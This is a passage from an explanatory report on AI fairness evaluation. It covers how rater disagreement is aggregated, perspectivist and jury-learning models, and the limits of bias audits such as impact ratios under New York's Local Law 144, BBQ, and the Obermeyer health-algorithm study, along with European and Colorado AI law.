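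The case for treating in-group ratings as correct is weaker when the question is whether a reply promotes hatred, since that depends partly on how the reply affects readers outside the group. An out-group rater who objects that a chatbot did not challenge a racist remark may be right, even if most in-group raters were thinking about something else. The terms "missed harm" and "amplified harm" assume that the in-group is correct, so they suit the question about reactions better than the question about promoting hatred.

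Using another standard does not avoid the problem, because someone has to choose it. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, checked whether the images in DIVE that each group scored higher were also more harmful by an outside standard. Latinx and East Asian raters matched least well with the verdicts of trained raters who followed written guidelines, while Black raters matched least well with the judgment of the rest of the crowd. A developer who dropped "unreliable" raters would therefore drop different people depending on the standard, and Mishra and colleagues say nobody should use their measure to exclude a group.

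Three in-group raters are also a small sample of the group. If 70% of the group would find a post toxic, a majority of three raters would call it harmless 22% of the time. In the two-type model above, a program that always gave the group's true majority view would match the three-person labels only 88% of the time. LlamaCitizen's 75.2% looks better compared with 88% than with 100%, and some of its apparent errors were probably faults in the labels.

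### When the group is divided

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research. The participants labelled 100 posts for each of three slurs, and each participant belonged to a group that had reclaimed that slur. Agreement was 0.06 for posts containing the n-word, 0.15 for a homophobic slur and 0.21 for a sexist one.

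The posts often gave little clue about who was speaking or why. But agreement was only 0.18 even when participants considered whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the group, compared with 0.15 for an outside author. In interviews, seven participants linked their views to their families and personal histories. The study was very small and the participants had no training in the task, so the exact figures may not mean much. The disagreement is still striking because the participants came from one professional field and presumably had more similar backgrounds than the group at large. Two of the researchers had also worked on ModelCitizens, and the newer paper concludes that membership alone does not make a person's labels a gold standard.

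One way to handle disagreement between raters is to have them discuss it. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a project in which people labelling hate speech discussed their disagreements and came to understand each other's reasoning. Weidinger and colleagues used a less demanding version, in which a third rater read both explanations and gave a further judgment if two raters were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale. The third rater was matched to the target group, unlike the outsider who settled disputes for Kim and colleagues. Both approaches can reveal that two people understood the instructions differently, but neither will produce agreement between wheelchair users who simply feel differently about being praised. Discussion might also pressure less confident raters to give way.

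A developer can instead report the split, for example that 35% of wheelchair users found a reply condescending. This takes far more than three raters. With 100, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The developer could then check whether the split is related to differences in experience, such as how long people have used a wheelchair or how often strangers comment on it.

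The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do, and that depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. The other 65% lose very little if the chatbot leaves out a compliment about shopping, so a substantial minority's objection may be reason enough to drop it. Deleting a post that contains a reclaimed slur silences its author, who may belong to the group the rule is meant to protect, so a moderator should want much stronger agreement before deleting it.

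## What is lost when many judgments become one label?

Most developers want a single label for each reply, so they combine the raters' judgments, usually by majority vote or averaging, a step researchers call aggregation. When four raters outvote a panel's only wheelchair user about the compliment, the reply is labeled harmless, just as it would have been without her judgment.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

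If a group makes up 13% of a rater pool and a platform assigns five raters at random to each item, about half the items will have no rater from the group (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Another 37% will have exactly one, and 11% will have two. It takes three votes to decide a label, and only 1.8% of items will have three or more raters from the group.

If every member of the group sees a harm that nobody else sees, members will rate half the items but determine the label on fewer than one in fifty. Assigning more raters to each item makes this worse. With 15 raters per item, 88% of items have at least one rater from the group, but members form a majority on only about one item in 4,500.

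The group has more influence when other raters are divided. If 30% of the others also flag the harm, panels of five will flag about 30% of items, compared with 16% if the group's members judged like everyone else. Majority voting therefore hides a minority's view most completely when no one else shares it, which is likely for a harm that people mainly recognise from experience.

Majority voting protects a dataset from careless answers, because four attentive raters will usually outvote someone who clicks at random. But a developer who keeps only the final label can't tell a careless rater from a wheelchair user who objects to every compliment of this kind, because the pattern in her objections is visible only in the individual records.

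Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well raters agreed with the majority labels in three published datasets. In one, which recorded whether people saw tweets as positive or negative, agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 among White raters and 0.37 among Black raters. That gap is small compared with the variation within each group. The result of the significance test also deserves some caution, because the test seems to count about 2,390 observations although only 1,481 people rated the tweets.

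Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. The tweet data support only part of this conclusion, since men and women agreed with the majority about equally. Some individuals agreed with the majority far less than any group did on average. In a dataset about emotions, 27 of the 82 raters had very low agreement with the majority's labels for disgust.

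### Deleting a view and diluting it

Perspectival homogenisation is Fazelpour and Fleisher's term for the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement. It can take two forms, exclusion and attenuation. Exclusion removes a view entirely, as when a four-to-one vote produces the label "harmless". Attenuation counts the view but reduces its effect. If four raters score the compliment 1 for harm on a scale from 0 to 4 and the wheelchair user scores it 4, the average is 1.6. Her score raises the average, but the reply still passes if the developer acts only on averages of 2 or more. Scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 also average 1.6, so a developer who sees only the average can't tell one strong objection from widespread mild unease.

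The word "relevant" limits the definition. When a rater disagrees because they misread the instructions, their label adds no knowledge, and a developer can discard it without loss. The definition also covers ways to homogenise a dataset other than voting, such as recruiting too few people from a group or publishing only the combined labels.

Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to check for the problem at every stage, partly because different teams, often in different organisations, handle different stages. A labelling team knows which judgments it is about to discard, even though it can't predict how its choices will affect a product two years later.

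### Publishing what each rater said

The easiest alternative is to publish the individual judgments. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail a dataset can give: one label per item, the share of raters who chose each label, each rater's labels under an anonymous number, or those labels with facts about the rater's background.

The developer has already paid for the individual ratings, so the main drawback of releasing them is the risk to raters' privacy. A row that lists someone's age, race, gender and education may identify her without her name. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels, and adding background information where developers can do so responsibly. Other researchers can then combine the labels differently. This is especially useful if the dataset was meant to survey people's beliefs. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective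 NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that reducing such a survey to single labels defeats its purpose.

A list of demographic facts doesn't show which of them mattered to a particular judgment. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowdworkers judge the fairness of short texts in two rounds, mark which parts of their identity felt relevant and give their reasons. The parts they marked varied from text to text, and some workers reconsidered their views. The task took 32 minutes on average and could leave workers feeling emotionally exposed. Few developers could do this for thousands of replies, though they might for a few dozen disputed ones.

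### Models that predict disagreement

Publishing labels doesn't change how a product behaves. For that, a developer has to train a model on the disagreement itself.

One way to preserve disagreement is to train a classifier on the distribution of labels instead of the majority label. If two of five raters flag a reply, an ordinary classifier learns that the reply is harmless. A classifier trained on the distribution learns that 40% of raters would call it harmful, and it predicts a similar percentage for each new reply. The main extra work is collecting more ratings. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that the percentage doesn't show who disagrees or why. A prediction of 13% could mean that a few people from every group dislike the reply, or that everyone in one small group does.

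Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead built a model with a separate output for each rater. A shared language model turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater turns those numbers into that rater's predicted label. Each rater's layer learns only from the posts that rater labelled, while the shared model learns from everyone's labels. For a new post, the model predicts each rater's label, and the developer can combine the predictions in any way.

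Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each rater's labels separately, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. When the model's predicted votes were combined by majority, they matched the real majority labels with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100. A model trained directly on the majority labels did slightly worse, at 57.3. Keeping the raters separate increased training time only slightly, from 20.5 to 22.3 minutes.

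The results were mixed on a dataset about emotions, where some of the 82 raters had labelled few posts. The new model beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions, and on four when Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels. If a wheelchair user rated only 40 replies, the model's layer for her would have very little to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes training models on clusters of raters who tend to agree, so that a model can learn about people with few labels from the labels of others in their cluster. Someone with unusual views might still be put in a cluster that doesn't match them.

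### Choosing a simulated jury

Jury learning, a method developed by Gordon and colleagues, lets the user decide whose predicted votes count. They started with 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model learns to predict how each person would score a new comment from its text and the person's earlier scores and background.

The user then fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by naming characteristics for them. Four seats might go to Black women, for example, and the rest to people of any background. For each new comment, the software randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this process 100 times and reports the median jury's verdict, along with the spread of the other juries' verdicts. It can also find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. The method mainly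 requires a dataset with background information on every rater and enough raters to fill each kind of seat.

The model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. Among the racial groups tested, predictions improved most for Black raters, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also had moderators of online communities design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original data. On average, the simulated juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, and the comments with reversed decisions were more divisive than the rest. Some of the reversals may be due to more accurate predictions rather than to who sat on the jury, because Gordon and colleagues compared the moderators' juries with a different kind of model, not with a simulated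 jury that mirrored the original raters.

The choice of jurors can also depend on the content. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicts which group a possibly offensive text targets, then how members of that group would rate it. The model predicted the targeted group's overall rating 22% better than a baseline that ignored individual raters.

Simulated jurors never discuss a case, and the real people they are modeled on never see the comments that the software votes on in their place. The method also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use its jury to deflect blame for its own decisions.

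### Why a person's record predicts better than a group

Users fill a simulated jury by demographic category, but much of the model's accuracy comes from information about individual raters. When Gordon and colleagues removed the raters' identities and kept their demographic details, the model's average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81.

The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose 65% of wheelchair users dislike being called inspiring. A program that predicts dislike for every wheelchair user will be wrong about 35% of them. If a wheelchair user has already rated twenty such compliments and liked them all, her own ratings are a much better guide to how she will rate the next one than the group average is.

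*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information improves a model that already learns from each person's own ratings. The study used ratings from 5,002 people in the dataset behind jury learning. It extended Davani and colleagues' design with layers shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. These layers did not significantly improve the model, and layers for randomly assigned groups worked about as well.

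For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on five tasks, such as judging politeness and offensiveness, with 2,614 American raters in all. The model predicted a rater's judgments of new texts much better when the input included that person's identity number than when it included their age, gender, race and education. Adding these demographics to the identity number made no substantial difference. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics barely improved the predictions.

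Demographics had seemed to help with raters the model had already seen, but mainly with those whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. The model was using that combination to identify individual raters. This may also have inflated the measured performance of the version of jury learning that had only demographic details.

*When the Majority is Wrong* reports the opposite result: demographics improved predictions and annotators' ID numbers made them worse. Subject matter may explain some of the conflict. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) expected group information to help more when the texts concern those groups, and *When the Majority is Wrong* looked specifically at targeted groups. Even there, according to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, race helped to predict ratings of hate speech but gender and education did not.

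The make-up of a panel can still matter, since a modest difference between groups can decide a large panel's verdict. But a developer can't expect a demographic description to replace a wheelchair user's ratings, whether the description is used in a trained model or in a prompt that tells a chatbot to respond as one.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods, including Davani and colleagues' but not jury learning, on 46 datasets. Even with a person's own ratings to learn from, the methods were less accurate for people who often disagreed with other raters. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. People who had supplied more ratings didn't get significantly better predictions.

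One likely cause is that a model with limited data on someone defaults to the average answer, which is least accurate for people with unusual views. If jury learning has the same weakness, a user might add wheelchair users to a jury for their ability to notice condescension, but get simulated jurors that detect less of it than real wheelchair users would.

### Three ways to weight a panel

A developer who keeps every judgment still has to decide how much weight to give each one. In an invented example, 100 wheelchair users, 100 people with other disabilities and 100 non-disabled people judge two chatbot replies. The first is the compliment about shopping, which 80 wheelchair users, 55 people with other disabilities and 20 non-disabled people object to. The second is a joke that wheelchair users often tell about themselves, which 10, 30 and 60 people object to, in the same order. Wheelchair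 users make up 2% of the example's population, people with other disabilities 18% and non-disabled people 80%. The developer rejects a reply if the weighted share of objections exceeds 50%.

Weighting in proportion to the population gives the compliment 0.02 × 80 + 0.18 × 55 + 0.80 × 20, or about 28%. The equal rule gives each group a third of the weight. The priority rule gives half the weight to wheelchair users, whom both replies are about, and divides the rest between the other groups in proportion to their size.

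| Weighting rule | Objections to the compliment | Objections to the joke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to the population | 28% | 54% |
| Equal by group | 52% | 33% |
| Priority to wheelchair users | 53% | 32% |

Proportional weighting keeps the compliment and rejects the joke, while the other two rules do the reverse.

Proportional weighting counts everyone's opinion the same, which is the democratic case for it. Statistically, it gives the best estimate of how the whole population would react, and it can correct a skewed pool. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* notes that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately young and white, and a developer can compensate by counting under-represented raters' labels more heavily. Counting each person the same is also a fair way to measure total harm if a reply would hurt everyone about equally, but a poor way if it would hurt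 a few people badly and the rest would hardly notice.

Equal weighting gives each group the same influence on the result, so a large group can't outvote the others every time. Having the same number of raters from each group also lets a developer compare the groups with similar precision, although the combined figure no longer estimates what the population thinks. If the developer doesn't know which group a system will harm, equal weights make it less likely that the harmed group's judgments are overlooked.

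But the result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer merges all disabled people into one group, in which wheelchair users count for a tenth, objections to the compliment fall from 52% to 39% and the reply passes, even though nobody has changed their mind. Fazelpour and Fleisher discuss the related question of how an AI system should present competing opinions to users. They suggest a balanced presentation when the opinions are equally justified, and a proportional one when there is a justified consensus. Applying that test to a panel would require the developer to judge the merits of the disagreement before weighting the votes.

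The democratic argument for priority is that people should have more say over decisions that affect them more. The statistical argument is the same as the one for in-group labels: wheelchair users' answers are direct evidence of their own reactions. The harm-based argument is that mistakes harm them most. In Gordon and colleagues' study, 10 of the 16 moderators gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, and they seem to have done so because of the potential harm.

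Giving priority to a group works badly if the panel includes few of its members. In a panel of 100 that mirrors the invented population, two wheelchair users would share half the weight, and the result would be about as unreliable as that of an unweighted panel of eight. The developer would need to recruit many more wheelchair users rather than multiply two people's votes. It is also not always clear who is most affected, because the person who posted the joke has a stake too if a platform deletes it.

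### When the system has to choose

An objection to all of these methods is that a deployed system must still make one decision. However carefully the developer has recorded the disagreement, the chatbot either gives the compliment or doesn't. Gordon and colleagues concede that the median jury also produces a single answer, and that users could mistake it for a view the whole group shares. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* adds that most research in this area still scores models against majority labels, partly because nobody has a good alternative for judging a single output.

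Combining the judgments late helps because a majority label commits the developer to one rule before anyone knows how the label will be used. If the model instead predicts each rater's judgment, a forum for disabled people and a general news site could use the same model with different juries of raters, without collecting new ratings.

The developer can also send posts to a human moderator when the model predicts that raters would disagree, as Davani and colleagues suggest. On their Gab data, predicted disagreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so it would identify many of the errors. But "wrong" here means different from the majority vote, and some errors came with no sign of disagreement. Human review also costs money, and if the reviewers are all outsiders, they may overrule the same people that the majority did.

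Some decisions have more than two options. The chatbot can describe the step-free entrance and leave out the compliment. A platform can put a warning on a post instead of deleting it, or let users set their own filters.

When a platform must delete a post or leave it up, some people will lose under any rule. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones, so that people can challenge the choice of jurors as lawyers can in an American court. An organisation with an ordinary classifier could allow a similar challenge by publishing who its raters were and how it combined their votes.

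## What can a standard bias audit detect?

Panels are slow and expensive because people have to read every reply. Many auditors instead compare a statistic between groups, such as an error rate or the share of applicants selected. Other people can repeat the calculation, and legislators can write it into a rule. But someone first has to decide which groups to compare and what to count, and a harm that nobody considered then is unlikely to show up in the result.

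### Error rates by subgroup

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. IBM's software got 12.1% of the pictures wrong. Its error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. An auditor who looked at gender and skin colour separately would have missed the higher error rate for darker-skinned women. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, name the study as an example of a measurement that led to important changes in AI models.

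A standard bias audit needs a correct answer for every item and a group label for every person. It can check whether a chatbot's statement about a step-free entrance is right, but it can't check a compliment about shopping, because that has no correct answer.

Equal error rates also don't show whether software should be doing the task at all. Wang and colleagues mention that some blind people want picture descriptions to include a person's apparent gender, while transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing it. More accurate software would help the blind users but wouldn't address that objection.

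### Selection rates and the impact ratio

Auditors can seldom check a hiring tool's decisions against correct answers, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. They therefore tend to compare how often the tool selects people from each group. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80.

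Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators have used, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.80, and one more rejection would put it below the threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination.

The calculation needs only the applicants' groups and the tool's decisions, so an auditor can do it without knowing how the software works. But it doesn't explain a gap, which could come from the software or from differences in who applied for which jobs. It also leaves out people who gave up on the application form. And an employer could raise the women's ratio to 1.00 by rejecting 60 more men, without selecting any more women. Wang and colleagues call this "leveling-down".

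### When only ten people apply

Suppose ten wheelchair users apply to the same employer and the tool selects two. Their selection rate is 20%, which divided by the men's 30% gives an impact ratio of 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 1.00. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 3% to 56%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere between 0.08 and 1.85. The tool might be rejecting almost every wheelchair user, or it might be favouring them.

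An auditor who relied on the ratio alone would sometimes flag a tool that selects both groups at the same rate and sometimes miss a real disparity. If the tool selected wheelchair users at 30%, the same rate as men, the ratio for a group of ten wheelchair users would fall below 0.80 about 38% of the time. If it selected them at 15%, the ratio would be 0.80 or higher about 18% of the time.

*Gender Shades* gives auditors a good reason to examine combinations of characteristics, but each added characteristic makes the group smaller. In the next invented example, an employer has 10,000 applicants and selects 30% of the most-selected group and 20% of each group in the table.

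| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants | 1,000 | 200 | 0.67 | 18% to 23% |
| Black disabled applicants | 100 | 20 | 0.67 | 13% to 29% |
| Black disabled women | 50 | 10 | 0.67 | 10% to 34% |
| Black women who use wheelchairs | 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3% to 56% |
| Black women over 50 who use wheelchairs | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1% to 72% |

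The ratio is the same in every row, but from the third row down the interval includes 30%, so the auditor can no longer rule out equal treatment. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem by collecting enough photographs of each group, but an auditor who relies on an employer's records is limited to the people who applied.

Combining records from several years or several employers gives larger groups. But one employer may use the tool fairly and another unfairly, and the combined figure would hide that difference.

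### Changing one feature at a time

Auditors can make up for a shortage of real applicants by creating fictional ones. In a paired test, the auditor gives a system two inputs that differ in one feature and compares the outputs, as in the autism experiment with two résumés. An auditor can create as many pairs as the budget allows, even for a group with hardly any members in the real data.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues used pairs of texts in African American Language and standard American English. Some pairs differed only in dialect, not meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers asked language models what each writer was like, what job they might have, and how a court should treat them.

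The models matched the African American Language texts with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case where the text was the only information about the defendant, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for that dialect and 22.8% of the time for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages don't predict real sentencing, but the gap shows that the models reacted to dialect.

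When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly gave favourable descriptions. So an auditor who swapped only the words "Black" and "white" could have passed a model that still judged people by how they wrote. To find the problem, someone had to know that dialect can reveal race and that people face prejudice because of their dialect.

An audit that compares outputs can flag differences that do no harm and miss unfairness when the outputs are identical. Wang and colleagues criticise tests that take identical treatment as the ideal, because the same mistake can hurt some groups more than others. For example, labelling a photograph of a person as a gorilla is worse for people whom racists have long compared to apes. With the supermarket question, a chatbot that ignored the wheelchair might give everyone the same directions, which would be useless to the wheelchair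 user.

### Questions about stereotypes

Developers often test language models with fixed sets of questions. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which covers nine kinds of social difference, including disability. A typical question describes two people, such as a boy and a girl in a maths class, and the model has to say which one struggles with maths. In one version the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Another version supplies the answer, to test whether the model's response matches the text or the stereotype.

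Suppose a model gets 100 BBQ questions that don't include enough information to answer. It correctly says that it can't tell on 80, and 15 of its other 20 answers fit the stereotype. BBQ first calculates 2 × (15 ÷ 20) − 1 = 0.5, which would be 0 if half of the wrong answers fit the stereotype, then multiplies this by the error rate, 0.2, to give a bias score of 0.10. A model that nearly always says it can't tell will therefore score close to zero, whatever it might write in a conversation.

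A standard bias audit is cheap to run and gives every model the same questions, so a developer can easily check whether a new version is worse than the last. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic reported BBQ results for Claude 3. They warn that multiple-choice answers don't necessarily predict what a model writes freely, and that such tests miss harm caused by a model's choice of words. For example, many disabled people care whether a model writes "disabled person" or "person with a disability".

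The questions also cover only stereotypes that the test's makers had found and written down. The stereotypes in BBQ come from English-speaking American settings, so an Indian company could test a model with strong caste prejudice and still see an excellent score.

### New York's rules for hiring tools

Local Law 144 relies on the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to calculate the ratio at least once a year and the employer to publish a summary. The auditor compares men with women, then seven categories of race and ethnicity, then the 14 combinations of the two. Employers already use these categories for federal workforce reports, so the law adds little new data collection.

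The list omits age, pregnancy and disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research which found that industry lobbying helped keep them off. Disability would also be difficult to cover, since many applicants don't tell employers about one, often because they expect it to count against them.

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. The rule uses a group's share of applicants, even though the reliability of its ratio depends mainly on the number of people in the group. In one of the department's worked examples, 41 of 2,571 applicants (1.6%) are Native American, so an auditor could omit them. In another, four of 168 applicants (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so the auditor must include them. Three of the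 four scored above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, even though that is enough for a fairly precise estimate. A minimum number would make more sense than a minimum share. The rules could also require confidence intervals, which they currently don't.

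For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and they are nine men and one woman, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits and had to use the formula they criticised.

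The law sets no pass mark and does not require employers to act on the result. Its main benefit is that it gives outsiders far more figures to examine than they would otherwise have, including counts that let them check an auditor's arithmetic.

### What the published audits showed

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. The others may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do.

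Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. They report that the earlier study found 96% of individual ratios above 0.80. The two results are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.80, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one such ratio.

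Chance probably explains some of these low ratios. They all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, where groups are usually smaller than in comparisons of men with women. If a tool had a true selection rate of 30% for each of 14 groups of 100 people, at least one group's observed rate would fall below 0.80 of that 30% in about two audits out of three. Low ratios are even more common in practice because the formula compares each group with the most-selected one, whose rate is likely to be high partly by luck. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had less than four-fifths of a white group's selection rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

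Missing information is a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the department's first example, the tool selected 18 of the 41 Native American applicants, and the race or sex of another 250 people was unknown. The true selection rate for Native American applicants could then be as low as 6% (18 ÷ 291) or as high as 92% (268 ÷ 291), so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

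Under that deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed their missing data could have been below 0.80. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits provided little information about real applicants. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which tends to produce similar results for every group whatever the tool does. Other employers relied on records pooled from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

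The city has done little to correct this. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller examined enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

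### An audit of the wrong target

Even with complete data and large groups, an audit can miss a serious harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one such harm, in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

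An auditor could easily have passed this algorithm. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same health care costs, so the scores were fair as predictions of cost. The algorithm didn't use race, so a paired test that changed only the race on a patient's record would have found no difference.

The impact ratio would have suggested bias against the wrong group. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients studied but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected, so white patients' selection rate was only about 65% of Black patients' rate. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have reported possible bias against white patients. The ratio did not account for how ill people were.

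Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health, the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that the algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing". A simulation of selection by need swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the algorithm to predict chronic illness instead of cost had a smaller effect, raising Black patients' share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

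Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the system's objective and what alternatives they considered, and want affected communities to influence that objective before anyone uses the system. Someone who had put off treatment because of the cost could have told the designers that low spending doesn't mean good health. The researchers reached the same conclusion from medical records, but lived experience might have exposed the problem before the algorithm was in use.

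### Collecting sensitive data in Europe

To calculate a selection rate for disabled people, an auditor has to know who is disabled. European privacy law restricts the use of this information. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. Providers of these systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not suffice. Providers must limit who can see the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

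In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. The argument for the extension is that a company can't correct a disparity it can't measure, and low-risk systems can be biased too. The argument against it is that every new store of health or ethnicity data can leak or be used for something else. By August 2026, according to Ragnedda and Ruiu, the EU had agreed to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems while officials finished the technical standards.

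The exception only permits companies to use the data. It doesn't oblige applicants to reveal a disability, so an auditor still wouldn't know many applicants' disability status.

### Colorado replaces its AI law

Colorado's 2024 AI law went further than New York's. It would have required companies using AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to assess their systems' impact. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and CFO Dive reports that xAI called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

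The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in it. The person can then correct false personal data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable.

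Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). CFO Dive reports that the governor and other state officials were concerned about the first law's possible effects on innovation and competition. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that the state's draft rules go beyond the law and that the state has provided no figures for the cost of compliance.

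Companies may still choose to test their systems. The law firm Goodwin notes in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that neither the maker nor the user of a tool can shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, which may encourage both to keep safeguards the law no longer requires.

Individual explanations can expose errors that a group average would hide, such as a false criminal record, but they are a poor way to find discrimination. James Coleman, the president of Colorado's Senate, told CBS News that he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied two weeks later as James and got it. He had in effect run a paired test on the employer. A single pair could be a coincidence, but if he had applied only as Rashad, he would have had nothing to compare the silence with. An explanation from the company would not have shown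 how the software treated anyone else.

### Two federal ideas of bias

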